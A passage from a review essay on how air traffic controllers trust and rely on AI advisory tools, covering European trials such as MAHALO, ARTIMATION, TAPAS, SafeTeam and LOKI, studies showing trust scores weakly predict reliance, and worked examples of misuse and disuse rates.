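Personal advice did well in Sweden but did worse than optimal advice in Italy. In Italy's conflict A, controllers rated the personal advice as less similar to their own solutions than the optimal advice was, so the personal models were probably poor copies of how the controllers solved conflicts. The researchers had too little data to train the models by machine learning and instead built each one from patterns in a controller's six solutions per conflict. Most controllers had not been consistent across those six, so the Italian result is weak evidence against personal advice, but it shows that such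 advice is hard to produce.

The distance between the aircraft explains the results better. Controllers differ in how much room they like to leave, and the optimal model aimed for about 7 nautical miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden. Westin and colleagues split the controllers into two halves by how close their usual distance was to the optimal advice. They found 11 significant differences between the halves, and in 10 of them the closer half responded better. Seven measures, three levels of explanation and four combinations of site and conflict allow 84 comparisons, of which about four would be significant by chance. The measures overlap, so the 11 differences are weaker evidence than they seem, but their consistent direction is hard to dismiss. In one comparison, the closer half typically left the advised distance unchanged, while the other half changed it by 2.6 miles.

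These results are about preference. CORDIS lists trust among the outcomes MAHALO set out to study, but none of the seven measures in the paper is a trust rating. Workload ratings differed between the models in only one of the four combinations, and even there no two models differed significantly.

Personalised advice could also make reliance worse. A tool that copies a controller's habits will copy the bad ones too, and the controller is unlikely to notice a mistake they would have made themselves. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, also warn that a system imitating one controller may perform below its best. But they report that some controllers rejected valid solutions simply because their own would have been different. Personalisation could reduce this kind of disuse.

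### When an explanation lowers agreement

MAHALO also varied how much the display explained. At the lowest level, controllers saw only a line showing the new heading. The middle level added a diagram of which headings and speeds would bring the two aircraft into conflict, and the highest added text that included the distance the advice was meant to achieve. Westin and colleagues expected controllers to respond better to fuller explanations. They found no significant overall effect, though responses tended to be worse with fuller explanations.

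The full explanation probably made some controllers realise that they disagreed with the advice. In Italy's conflict A, when only the heading line was shown, controllers whose usual distance was further from the optimal advice agreed with it more than the others did. With the full explanation, they agreed with it less than the others did, although this difference wasn't significant. If the pattern is real, some controllers who saw only the heading line didn't know what they were agreeing to. Westin and colleagues conclude that an explanation should help controllers judge whether a solution suits the situation, even if they then reject it.

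By contrast, explanations raised trust in a SafeTeam study. The project's assistant is for supervisors, who decide how to divide the airspace among the controllers on duty. It uses a formula to score how complex the traffic in each possible sector will be over the next hour. SafeTeam's *Human-machine collaboration in en-route operations* (2025) describes an online test in which six supervisors from Hungary, Spain and Italy each completed 30 trials. In each trial, they had to choose the best of three ways to split a simple airspace between two controllers.

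In every trial, the supervisors first chose using only the number of aircraft, then chose again after seeing the complexity scores. In half of the trials, the second display also explained the scores. It showed the potential conflicts, the aircraft that would not conflict with any others, and how the numbers of both would change over the hour. After choosing, supervisors rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in their answer and how much they trusted the score.

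| Measure | Effect of adding the explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Trust in the score | Higher |
| Confidence in their own answer | No clear change |
| Number of choices changed after seeing the score | No clear change |
| Best option chosen | More often |

SafeTeam presents these results as tendencies because six people are too few for most statistical tests. The improvement in choices is also partly circular. The researchers used the complexity score to help define the best option, so a supervisor who just followed the score would usually have chosen that option.

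In the most informative trials, following the score was a mistake. The score slightly favoured one option, but the way the traffic would develop favoured another. The explanation contained the information needed to see this, but supervisors still did worse in these trials, apparently because they followed the score. The explanation seems to have raised their trust without helping them notice when not to follow the tool's answer.

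The supervisors may have had good reasons, since they had at most 45 seconds to study each display, and someone could reasonably think that a lower score outweighs a better trend. But they also identified a gap in the explanation. Of seven statements about it, they gave the lowest rating to the one saying that it showed how accurate the score was. Calibrating trust in a tool depends on knowing how often its answers are right, which is different from knowing how it calculates them.

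### Heat maps, experts and students

ARTIMATION, another SESAR project, measured workload with EEG. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) tested 11 experts and 10 students at ENAC in Toulouse. Seven of the experts were instructors there, and the students were about to start work at control centres.

The AI was a genetic algorithm that generated many sets of flight paths, kept mostly the best, then combined and altered them to find better ones. It judged each set by how long any conflict lasted, how long the paths were and how many turns they needed. The "black box" display showed participants only the chosen solution and the instructions to give. The heat map used all the paths the algorithm had tried, and coloured the safe areas for each aircraft green and the dangerous ones red. A controller could use it to check whether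 an aircraft could turn left instead of right, or stay on its new heading for longer.

| Outcome | Heat map compared with black box | Students compared with experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workload (EEG) | Lower (p = 0.034) | No significant difference |
| Willingness to use the tool | Higher (p = 0.048) | Higher (p = 0.002) |
| Expected benefit to their work | No significant difference | Higher (p < 0.001) |
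| Acceptance (EEG) | No significant difference (p = 0.070) | No significant difference (p = 0.094) |

Neither of the heat map's two significant effects would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests, which for four outcomes requires a p-value below 0.0125. Cocchioni and colleagues also mention a third display in the experiment, which presented a story about the solution, but Cartocci and colleagues analyse only two. The heat map accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the workload index. It accounted for 7% of the variation in willingness to use the tool, compared with 25% for the difference between students and experts.

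Alpha waves usually weaken when people have more to look at, so the busier heat map should have raised the index. It fell instead, which is one point in favour of the workload result. The heat map may have made the advice easier to understand, but participants may also have thought less about the advice because it looked convincing. Cartocci and colleagues did not record response times or errors, which could have helped to separate these explanations.

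In interviews, the experts preferred the black box, even though their EEG-measured workload was lower with the heat map. They worried that the heat map would clutter the radar display and hide important information, and found a single clear solution quicker to use. Both results may be right, because the EEG reflects the effort of judging one proposal in an experiment, whereas the experts were probably imagining a busy shift with the heat map on their screen. Students liked the heat map's clarity but were open to either display.

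Participants also rated their trust in the tool, but the paper doesn't report the scores. In the interviews, both groups described limited trust, mainly because they had had little training with the tool and could not see enough of how it worked. Students were more willing to treat the AI's solutions as equal to their own. When the AI's solution differed from theirs, some participants, especially students, began to doubt their own. Abandoning a good plan just because the AI suggested a different one would be relying on it too much.

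It is hard to say whether experience caused the difference between the groups. The experts were 41 years old on average and the students 22, so the students may have been more used to new technology. Students may also have less confidence in their own solutions. A trial could separate some of these causes by including newly licensed controllers of different ages.

### How much explanation there is time for

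The explanation that works best when planning the next day's traffic may be useless to a controller who has a few minutes to solve a conflict. TAPAS, an AI project that CRIDA coordinated, tested both situations with staff from ENAIRE, the Spanish air traffic control provider. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* (Valle, Lema and colleagues) describes two tools. One plans flight delays a day ahead to prevent sectors from becoming overcrowded. The other looks for conflicts up to ten minutes ahead and suggests changes of altitude, heading or speed.

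Staff used each tool over three days at three levels of automation. At levels 1 and 2, the person starts every action, and the system gives more support at level 2. At level 3, the system acts and the person monitors it. The researchers observed the sessions, held debriefings and used questionnaires on workload and situation awareness. They do not report scores or the number of participants, so their findings are best read as a summary of what users said.

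The planners could open a decision tree showing why the AI had delayed a particular flight. They found the explanations appropriate but too detailed for daily work, and thought the detail would be more useful in training and certification. They also accepted level 3 without much explanation. EUROCONTROL already uses an algorithm called CASA to allocate delays, and planners trust it because it works, although they can't see how.

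The conflict tool's display listed the aircraft involved, the time left, how close they would come and a ranked set of solutions. Controllers said this was enough information, and most wanted to see only one solution unless they asked for more. They had mixed views on level 3 because they feared that controllers who only monitor will lose the skill to take over.

Controllers in TAPAS tended to accept a suggestion they disagreed with if it solved the conflict, while those in MAHALO often adjusted the heading to suit themselves. This difference may have more to do with the controls than with the controllers' trust. MAHALO made small adjustments easy, but at level 3 in TAPAS the system had already carried out its solution, so a controller who disagreed would have had to undo it. An acceptance rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what else the controllers could have done. The Italian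 half of MAHALO, for example, had no button for rejecting the advice.

In line with these findings, Fennedy and co-workers, cited by Cartocci and colleagues, found that explanations were most valuable when controllers had to document a decision or disagreed with the AI, and often unnecessary when the AI did what they expected. Showing explanations only on request would suit this pattern, but a controller is unlikely to request one when the advice is wrong but looks right.

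### Sharing a sector with a digital controller

DIRC, a digital controller from the German Aerospace Center's (DLR) four-year LOKI project, does more than give advice. It can guide some of the aircraft in a sector while a human controller guides the rest. DLR's announcement, *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026), reports that in simulations the two together handled up to 25% more traffic than the sector's current maximum. The announcement does not include trust or workload results or the number of controllers who took part.

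Controllers' workload depends on more than the number of aircraft. In an early exercise for SafeTeam's complexity score, eight controllers rated traffic scenarios from 0 to 10. Two scenarios each had 60 aircraft, but the one with 30 potential conflicts averaged 9.4 and the one with none averaged 3.8. If DIRC handles the simple flights, as its designers intend, the human controller could have fewer aircraft but most of the difficult ones.

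The eight controllers also disagreed widely about the easier scenario, rating it from 1 to 7. SafeTeam's first formal validation found better agreement between controllers and software. Eight controllers watched 21 speeded-up videos of Austrian traffic, and their complexity ratings had an average correlation of 0.90 with the assistant's score. The researchers had chosen videos from across most of the scale, which makes a high correlation easier to get, and the controllers did not handle the traffic themselves. The score may still be a good guide to how demanding traffic looks, but the trial did not measure workload.

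DLR developed a digital controller, DIRC, partly because of workload. *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working*, by Böhm, Meier and colleagues, describes an earlier concept in which one person did the work of both the planner and the executive with the help of new tools. In simulations, this person could handle up to 80% of a sector's declared capacity, but the large number of tools added to the workload. DIRC was meant to avoid this by taking over flights completely. Controllers could then have the work of supervising DIRC instead of the work of using tools, and something similar may have happened in the CODA trial.

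Böhm and colleagues tested one part of that supervision with four controllers and six other experts. Participants looked at a picture of traffic, dealt with a request from the digital controller on a second display, then tried to spot what had changed in the picture. The researchers compared two designs for the second display.

| | Electronic flight strips | Copy of the radar picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
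| Overall rating (0 to 10) | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Glances between the displays | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Time to deal with the request | 19.6 seconds | 18.9 seconds |
| Changes spotted | 67% | 63% |

Participants preferred the copy of the radar picture and looked back and forth less when using it, but they missed about a third of the changes with either design. Some changes were hard to see, and no one did the task without the digital controller, so we can't tell from this test how many of the misses were due to the interruption. But missed changes are a problem that neither a trust questionnaire nor a usability rating would detect. In a later workshop, German and Austrian controllers tried a working prototype of DIRC's interface. Tyburzy, Renkhoff and colleagues (2025) report in *User Centered Interface Design for Human Autonomy Teaming in Air Traffic Control* that the controllers found it easier to use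 and more supportive than earlier versions.

DLR concludes that trust depends on training, gradual introduction and clear information about what the AI can and cannot do, as well as on performance. The TAPAS controllers valued reliable solutions more than explanations. These views are compatible if controllers most want to know when the tool works, which they can learn from experience or from someone who has tested it. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) likewise recommends training controllers in the strengths and limitations of AI agents.

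### Whether the advice was ever wrong

| Trial | Participants | Trust | Workload | Wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAHALO | 32 controllers | Not measured | Rated after each run | None described |
| ARTIMATION | 11 experts, 10 students | Rated, but no scores published | EEG | None described |
| TAPAS | Number not published | Discussed with users | Questionnaire, but no scores published | Malfunctions at level 3 |
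| SafeTeam, second validation | 6 supervisors | Rated after each choice | Not measured | Sometimes a slightly worse option |
| LOKI, display test | 4 controllers, 6 experts | Not measured | Not measured | None described |

Controllers can dislike advice that is sound. In MAHALO, the optimal model's suggestions were meant to keep aircraft between 6.6 and 10.7 nautical miles apart, well above the usual minimum of five. A controller who accepted every suggestion without looking would have kept the traffic safe, and would have had the same acceptance rate as one who checked each suggestion carefully and found it sound. Their acceptance rates could have differed only if some of the advice had been bad. ARTIMATION has the same problem, because a greater willingness to use the tool could mean justified trust or the beginnings of overtrust.

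SafeTeam came closer to testing appropriate reliance, because its supervisors sometimes had reason not to follow the score. But the score was only slightly wrong in those trials, and a poor choice would have divided the work less evenly rather than put two aircraft on a collision course.

TAPAS is the only one of these trials in which the researchers describe making an AI fail. In every such run, the controller noticed the malfunction and took over the remaining conflicts. Valle and colleagues say they expected this from well-trained controllers, but they don't report how many of these runs there were. Six runs without a miss, for example, would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with controllers missing up to 39% of such failures in the long run. The paper also doesn't describe the malfunction, which matters because a system that stops solving conflicts is much easier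 to catch than one that keeps working and occasionally suggests a plausible but dangerous turn.

The conflict tool may have given poor advice at other times too. Controllers asked for solutions that considered basic facts such as an aircraft's maximum altitude, which suggests some of its proposals did not. The researchers could have learned a lot by counting those proposals and recording which ones the controllers accepted.

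## Do trust scores predict whether people rely on a tool?

People who trust a tool more also tend to use it more, but the link is weak. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence, their word for reliance, and found a low average correlation across people. They also found that trust and use both rise when a tool becomes more reliable. Trust scores are therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a tool than for predicting which controllers will rely on it.

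### An average correlation of 0.15

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, gives figures from what appears to be an earlier version of the review. Patton looked for studies that measured both people's self-rated trust in an automated tool and whether they switched it on or followed its advice. In the 14 articles that qualified, correlations between trust and reliance averaged 0.15 and ranged from −0.23 to 0.71.

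A correlation of 0.15 means that differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in use. If both measures follow a normal distribution, about 55% of the controllers in the top half for trust will also be in the top half for use of the tool, compared with 50% if trust and use were unrelated.

The highest correlation, 0.71, comes from an experiment with only six people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.24 to 0.97. One large study by Chien and co-workers supplies about half of the data, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.44. Without it, the average weighted by sample size would be about 0.10. The average is therefore imprecise, but these studies provide little evidence of a strong correlation.

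The true link may be somewhat stronger, because inconsistent measurements weaken a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of trust measure × consistency of use measure)

If the consistency is 0.9 for the trust measure and 0.4 for the use measure, the observed correlation is 60% of the true one, so an observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true one of 0.25. A study will also find little correlation if nearly everyone uses the tool nearly all the time.

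Asking people how much they relied on a tool, instead of recording it, can make the link between trust and reliance look stronger than it is. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), participants supervising a robot rated their trust and, on an 11-point scale, how far they had relied on the automation. The two ratings rose together, perhaps partly because people want to give consistent answers. Even so, the fitted line predicted a reliance rating of 3.27 at zero trust, and reliance ratings varied more when trust was low.

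### When the tool improves

Patton also found six articles in which researchers varied a tool's reliability. Trust and use consistently rose and fell with reliability. Patton and Wickens later calculated that trust ratings rose twice as fast as use, so a project that assumed use would rise as much as trust would overestimate the increase in use. In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022) also found that participants in an air traffic conflict detection task trusted the less reliable aid less, and that its advice had a smaller effect on their choices.

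These results are compatible with a low correlation across people. Suppose four controllers try an old version of a conflict detector that is right 70% of the time and a new version that is right 90% of the time. They rate their trust in each version from 0 to 100, and researchers record the percentage of cases in which they use it.

| Controller | Trust in old version | Use of old version | Trust in new version | Use of new version |
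| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farid | 30 | 60% | 60 | 75% |
| Greta | 30 | 50% | 60 | 65% |
| Hugo | 60 | 60% | 90 | 75% |
| Ines | 60 | 50% | 90 | 65% |
| Average | 45 | 55% | 75 | 70% |

The new version raises average trust by 30 points and average use by 15. But with either version, Hugo and Ines trust the detector more than Farid and Greta do without using it more, so the correlation between trust and use across people is zero. Pooling all eight pairs of numbers gives a correlation of 0.59. A reader who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that Ines will use the detector more than Farid will.

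People can rate the same tool differently for reasons unrelated to the tool. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), trust after 40 trials depended both on how reliable the automation was and on how readily each person trusted automation in general, so a controller who trusts automation readily might give any tool high marks. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) found an average correlation of 0.41 between trust and features of the automation, but only 0.16 between trust and features of the person. This is another reason to expect trust scores to distinguish better between tools than between people.

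It is harder to say whether trust causes the increase in use. The better detector might raise trust and use separately. According to Patton, Bowden and co-workers changed only what people believed about a tool's reliability, and trust and use still changed together. So beliefs matter even when the tool stays the same, although people could act on a belief about reliability without also feeling trust. Use could also increase trust. Patton cites Sheridan's 1989 suggestion that people come to trust what they depend on because they want to trust it.

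### Controllers and students with conflict detectors

The best direct evidence from controllers comes from *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability* (Masalonis, 2003). In a real-time simulation, controllers used a tool to help them look for conflicts. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "Free Flight" scenarios, in which some aircraft departed from their flight plans. Masalonis warned one group about this weakness beforehand.

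The warned controllers trusted the tool less in Free Flight, as they should have. Yet overall they were more likely to say they accepted its judgements without question, which was usually right. Trust was associated with unquestioning acceptance only in the unwarned group.

One explanation is that the warned controllers knew when to accept the tool's judgement, while the others relied only on a general feeling. If so, trust scores will predict reliance best among controllers who know least about a tool. The evidence is limited because Masalonis measured acceptance by asking controllers about it. The warning also did not improve the warned controllers' overall performance. They were more likely to report conflicts, whether or not the conflicts were real.

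Mirchi and colleagues (2015) compared several trust questionnaires with the behaviour of student controllers. *How much should air traffic controllers trust new flight management systems*, an article in The Conversation by a researcher in the field, seems to describe the same study. Students on a 16-week course answered trust questions on the first day, at an exam in week nine and at the final exam. Overall, their trust rose during the course.

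By the final exam, the more trusting students were less likely to override the automation. For example, they were less likely to move two aircraft further apart when the conflict detector had found that the aircraft were already far enough apart. This is a good habit when the tool is right. But some of these students were also less aware of what was going on when traffic was heavy, which could be dangerous if the tool failed.

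The article doesn't report the correlations or the number of students. Trust scores were linked to behaviour only at the last of the three measurements, possibly because trust has to develop before it affects behaviour. The links could also be due to chance, since comparing several questionnaires with several behaviours on three occasions produces many correlations. The students were also still learning to control traffic, so those who understood traffic control least may have had the most reason to rely on the tool.

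### Trust minus self-confidence

A controller deciding whether to use a tool has to compare using it with working alone. Patton reports that Lee and Moray in 1992 and Riley in 1995 both found that trust was only part of this decision, and pointed to self-confidence as another. People use automation more when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves.

This could explain the four imaginary controllers. Suppose their confidence in finding conflicts without the detector is 40 for Farid, 60 for Greta, 70 for Hugo and 90 for Ines, and their use follows this rule:

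use = 65 + ½ × (trust − self-confidence)

With the old version, Farid's trust in the detector is 10 points below his self-confidence, and he uses it 60% of the time. Hugo trusts it twice as much as Farid does, but he is also more confident in himself, so his gap is also 10 points and he uses it equally often. Greta and Ines are each 30 points more confident in themselves than in the detector, and both use it 50% of the time. The rule predicts everyone's use exactly, but trust alone does not predict who uses the detector more.

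Patton ran three experiments on people's decisions to switch automation on. In the first, a warehouse management task, participants used the automation more when they trusted it more and were less confident in themselves. Making the task harder didn't change how much they used it, but it didn't change their self-confidence either. In the second, participants had to detect hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and use differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In the third, which used the same task, use depended on how hard people felt they were working. A change in traffic may therefore have little effect on reliance until controllers notice that they are struggling.

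The order of runs in a trial may also affect whether people use the tool. Patton reports that Moray and co-workers found people were more self-confident if they did a task by hand before doing it with automation. Many trials start with a baseline run without the tool, which could make participants less inclined to use it afterwards. The effect is probably smaller for controllers who have worked without the tool for years.

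Riley found that people's self-confidence did not accurately reflect their competence, and that their accuracy without automation did not correlate with how much they used it. Asking about self-confidence would take one extra question and may help a project predict who will use a tool, but not who should use it. Version 0.2a of SATI already had people rate their trust in the tool and in themselves as percentages, so a project using that form could subtract one from the other.

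### Usefulness, rules and liability

Controllers also use or ignore a tool for reasons that have little to do with trust or self-confidence. Some of the FRAP5 controllers ignored MTCD because they saw no use for it. Other controllers in a control room may have to use a tool because its output is part of an agreed procedure.

Hunt uses the theory of planned behaviour, from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, to allow for such reasons. In that theory, a person's intention to do something depends on their attitude towards it, what they think others expect of them, and how able they feel to do it.

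intention = (a × attitude) + (b × expectations of others) + (c × sense of control)

The weights differ between people and situations. Suppose they are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 in a control centre, and each term runs from 0 to 10. A controller who distrusts a tool (2), but whose managers insist on it (9) and who finds it easy to operate (8), scores 7.4 for intention to use it. A colleague who trusts the tool (9) and finds it just as easy, but works on a watch where nobody uses it (2), scores 4.6.

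In Hunt's own trial, the researchers asked three controllers to use the automation until they no longer could, and Hunt assumed that this instruction would outweigh their attitudes. Hunt measured reliance by comparing the speeds the tool advised with the speeds controllers gave to aircraft. The differences were related to the tool's predicted delay in two of the six error conditions, and only one of those two also produced a clear shift in trust ratings. Hunt concludes that trust and reliance are related but distinct. This is plausible, but the trial can't show how trust would affect a free choice, because the controllers were told to use the tool.

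Liability could lead controllers to rely on a tool more or less than their trust in it would suggest. A controller who expects to answer for an accident may check every suggestion from a tool they trust, or follow a warning they doubt because a judge could later ask why they ignored it.

### Seventeen Army aviators

A study by the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory gave people much more freedom. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 Army aviators in four trials of about five minutes each. The aviators did four tasks at once: keep a target in position with a joystick, manage resources, watch gauges and answer communications. They could hand any of these to automation, which was about 70% reliable in two trials and 90% in the other two.

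The researchers distinguished between delegation, when an aviator switched the automation on unprompted, and compliance, when an aviator switched it on after a prompt. Prompts appeared when performance dropped below a set level. Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire on their general propensity to trust automation. After each trial, they filled in the twelve-item Jian scale.

Neither questionnaire predicted delegation, compliance or the total time the automation was on. For the Jian scale, the p-value was 0.99 for delegation and 0.39 for compliance. Scores on each questionnaire did predict scores on the other (p = 0.047), so the answers were not just random. The task affected what the aviators delegated.

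| Task | Trials in which aviators delegated it (of 68) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managing resources | 59 | 87% |
| Tracking the target | 51 | 75% |
| Communications | 25 | 37% |
| Watching gauges | 24 | 35% |

Ranes and colleagues call this a gap between belief and behaviour. Their study is good evidence that trust did not have a large effect here, but it could easily have missed a small one. With 17 people, a measured correlation of zero would have a 95% interval from −0.48 to 0.48, which includes the average of 0.15 from Patton's review.

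The study's design also made it hard for a trust questionnaire to predict use. The aviators could use four kinds of automation but gave only one set of trust ratings per trial, so the ratings could not show that someone trusted the automation to manage resources but not to handle communications. The difference between 70% and 90% reliability might have changed trust and use together, but it had no significant effect on use. Perhaps the aviators didn't notice the difference in five minutes, or perhaps both versions were good enough to be worth using.

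Using the automation made sense, since task scores were 1.06 points higher for every additional 10 percentage points of time it was on. But the aviators did not report a lower workload when they used it more (p = 0.96), possibly because they kept checking it.

### High workload and missed failures

Workload affected compliance in the Army study, but trust did not. The average workload rating was 20.8 when aviators followed a prompt and 15.9 when they didn't. This suggests that busy people accept help because they need it. Prompts appeared only when performance was slipping, so the result is weaker evidence of how people respond to advice when they are coping well.

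If busy people use a tool regardless of their opinion of it, high workload should weaken the link between trust and reliance. Trust may even fall while reliance rises. In a study of 126 people, Pearson and colleagues (2016) found that trust in automation fell as workload rose. They also cite earlier research by Biros and co-workers in which people relied on automation more when their workload was higher. These were different studies with different tasks, so they don't prove that both changes happen in the same person.

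Patton found only three usable studies that varied workload and measured both trust and reliance, and their results conflict. In one, trust rose with workload, and people followed more of the tool's warnings but were less willing to assume all was well when it gave none. In another, neither trust nor reliance changed, but people looked at the automated task less often. In the third, people looked at it less even though their trust had fallen. The last two results make it harder to infer trust from eye movements, because people looked less without trusting more.

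Patton suggests that looking may be a better behavioural sign of trust than use, because people who trusted more tended to look less (average correlation −0.31). That average comes from only three correlations in two articles, one with 35 participants and the other with six. It excludes a study in which people had to open extra information instead of glancing at it. In that study, the more trusting people checked more.

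*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiments on workload and checking. In two experiments, 40 people worked on a simulated flight for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the gauges for faults, and they had to catch any fault the automation missed.

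*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on an experiment with 24 of these participants. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes, each lasting up to ten seconds. The automation always caught 14 of them for one group, always caught nine for another, and alternated between 14 and nine for a third. The researchers told everyone that the automation was imperfect, but asked them to focus on the other two tasks.

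People whose automation kept changing in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, far more than people whose automation had constant reliability. The constant-reliability group improved when the automation shut down completely for the last 20 minutes, but still did not catch up. In the 1993 paper, people who only had to watch the gauges caught the missed faults very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. So the problem appeared when people had several tasks at once and the automation's reliability stayed constant.

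The researchers called this complacency, which suggests too much trust. But people whose automation always missed seven of the 16 faults checked it no better than people whose automation missed only two. If good performance had raised trust and high trust had led to poor checking, the people with the more reliable automation should have done clearly worse. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed instead that people form a fixed view of an unchanging tool early on and stop questioning it. They did not report trust ratings in 1992, so readers can't tell whether a questionnaire would have identified the people who missed the most faults.

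A high trust score given after a run might well be misleading, because someone who misses a tool's errors has no reason to mark it down. Poor checking can therefore lead to high trust as well as result from it. For example, a planner who is busy with coordination while a conflict detector shows an empty list may miss the same conflict as the detector, then honestly give it full marks. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that experts become complacent as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it.

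### What trust scores might predict better

Defenders of trust questionnaires could reply that these studies expect too much of them. Whether a controller follows one warning depends on the traffic, the time available and what a colleague has just said. A general attitude should be better at predicting a long series of decisions than a single one. If trust has a correlation of r with each decision, and the decisions have an average correlation of c with one another, its correlation with the average of n decisions is

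r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1) × c))

With r and c both at 0.1, the correlation with the average of 100 decisions is 0.30, three times as high as for one decision. This is a sound argument against judging a questionnaire by single decisions, but it doesn't account for the results in Patton's review, because a record of how often someone used a tool is already an average over many decisions.

Trust scores might also predict whether controllers will adopt a tool. The FRAP5 controllers said they would not use a tool they did not trust. The controller who gave up on the speed advisory in Hunt's trial said afterwards that it was "jumping all over the place", even in runs without added errors. That controller would presumably have given the tool a low trust score, but Hunt left them out of the analysis, so it could not test whether trust predicts adoption. Simulations are generally poorly suited to testing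 this, because the organisers usually decide in advance which tools the participants will work with.

Trust scores are also promising for tracking changes within one person. If Greta always marks low and Hugo always marks high, comparing each of them with their own earlier marks removes that difference. In the invented example, every controller's trust rose by 30 points and their use of the detector by 15, although trust could not predict who used it more. The real evidence is weaker than the theory suggests, because most of the studies that varied reliability reported group averages, and the Army study found no link even though each aviator rated trust four times.

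More specific questions would probably also help. Hunt points out that when Masalonis and Parasuraman asked how much people trusted a tool's accuracy in a particular scenario, trained participants gave higher ratings where the tool was reliable than where it was not. Controllers could rate their trust in a conflict detector separately for level and climbing aircraft, and the project could then check whether they used it less where they trusted it less.

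Trust may also be worth measuring when it has no effect on use. The PHARE trials suggested that distrust can add to workload, and Patton argues that it may also cause stress in people who have to depend on the tool anyway. If two controllers follow the same procedure and rely equally on the same tool, but one finishes the shift much more tired, their trust scores could help to explain the difference.

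## How can appropriate reliance be measured directly?

Trust scores are a weak guide to reliance, so researchers who want to know whether controllers use a tool well should record, for each piece of advice, whether it was right and whether the controller followed it. The cases where the advice is wrong matter most, but a good tool produces very few of them in an ordinary trial.

### Two controllers and 200 advisories

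A hypothetical tool shows controllers when an aircraft can safely climb through other traffic. In a simulation, controllers A and B both receive the same 200 advisories. The climb is safe in 180 cases and would cause a conflict in the other 20.

| | Right advice (180) | Wrong advice (20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A followed | 171 | 12 |
| A overruled | 9 | 8 |
| B followed | 160 | 2 |
| B overruled | 20 | 18 |

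From these counts, the project can calculate four rates:

- acceptance rate = advisories followed / all advisories
- appropriate decisions = (right advice followed + wrong advice overruled) / all advisories
- misuse rate = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice
- disuse rate = right advice overruled / all right advice

| Measure | A | B | Someone who follows everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
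| Acceptance rate | 91.5% | 81% | 100% |
| Appropriate decisions | 89.5% | 89% | 90% |
| Misuse rate | 60% | 10% | 100% |
| Disuse rate | 5% | 11% | 0% |

A makes appropriate decisions slightly more often than B but accepts six times as many wrong advisories. The overall percentage doesn't show this because A's 11 extra good climbs outweigh its 10 extra conflicts. It also gives the highest score to someone who follows every advisory without checking it. A project should therefore report misuse and disuse separately. If it needs a single number, it can average the share of right advice followed and the share of wrong advice overruled, which gives A 67.5%, B 89.4% and the person who follows everything 50%.

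The same problem arises in reverse when nearly all the advice is wrong. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examined 315 short-term conflict alerts that a West African system produced over 11 months, and experts classified 313 of them as false. A controller who ignored every alert would have been right 99.4% of the time but would have ignored the two that were not false.

For a conflict detector, the table also has to include pairs of aircraft that the tool did not list, because an empty list is in effect advice to do nothing. People find an automated tool's misses harder to catch than its false alarms. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%, and they overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. The likely reason is that only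 false alarms draw attention to themselves. The task wasn't air traffic control, but that reason applies there too, so a project should count misses and false alarms separately.

The table can also leave out some of a tool's effects on safety. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, studied cases in Swedish airspace in which aircraft came too close although the conflict detection tool had worked as designed. They suggest that examining the tool's potential conflicts may leave controllers less time to search for conflicts themselves. A controller could therefore handle every listed conflict correctly and still miss another one.

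### What the controller thought first

The two-by-two table doesn't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. A controller who follows a wrong advisory may have abandoned a correct judgement, or may have already made the same mistake. To find out which, researchers ask people for their own decision before showing them the advice.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found three definitions of appropriate reliance. Ten studies used what they call the traditional view, which compares only the advice with the final decision, as the table above does. Ten used the appropriateness view, which Schemmer and co-workers introduced in 2023 and which is based on cases where the person's first judgement differed from the advice. Two used the dominance view, which depends on whether the technology's influence on the person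 was helpful or harmful.

Suppose A and B had judged each climb before they saw the advice.

| First judgement | Advice | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 150 cases, followed all | 150 cases, followed all |
| Wrong | Right | 30 cases, followed 21 | 30 cases, followed 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 cases, followed 6 | 18 cases, followed none |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 cases, followed all | 2 cases, followed all |

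The appropriateness view uses the two middle rows. Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's mistakes that they correct when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of their correct judgements that they keep when the advice is wrong.

relative AI reliance = switched to right advice / (switched to right advice + kept own mistake)

relative self-reliance = kept own right judgement / (kept own right judgement + switched to wrong advice)

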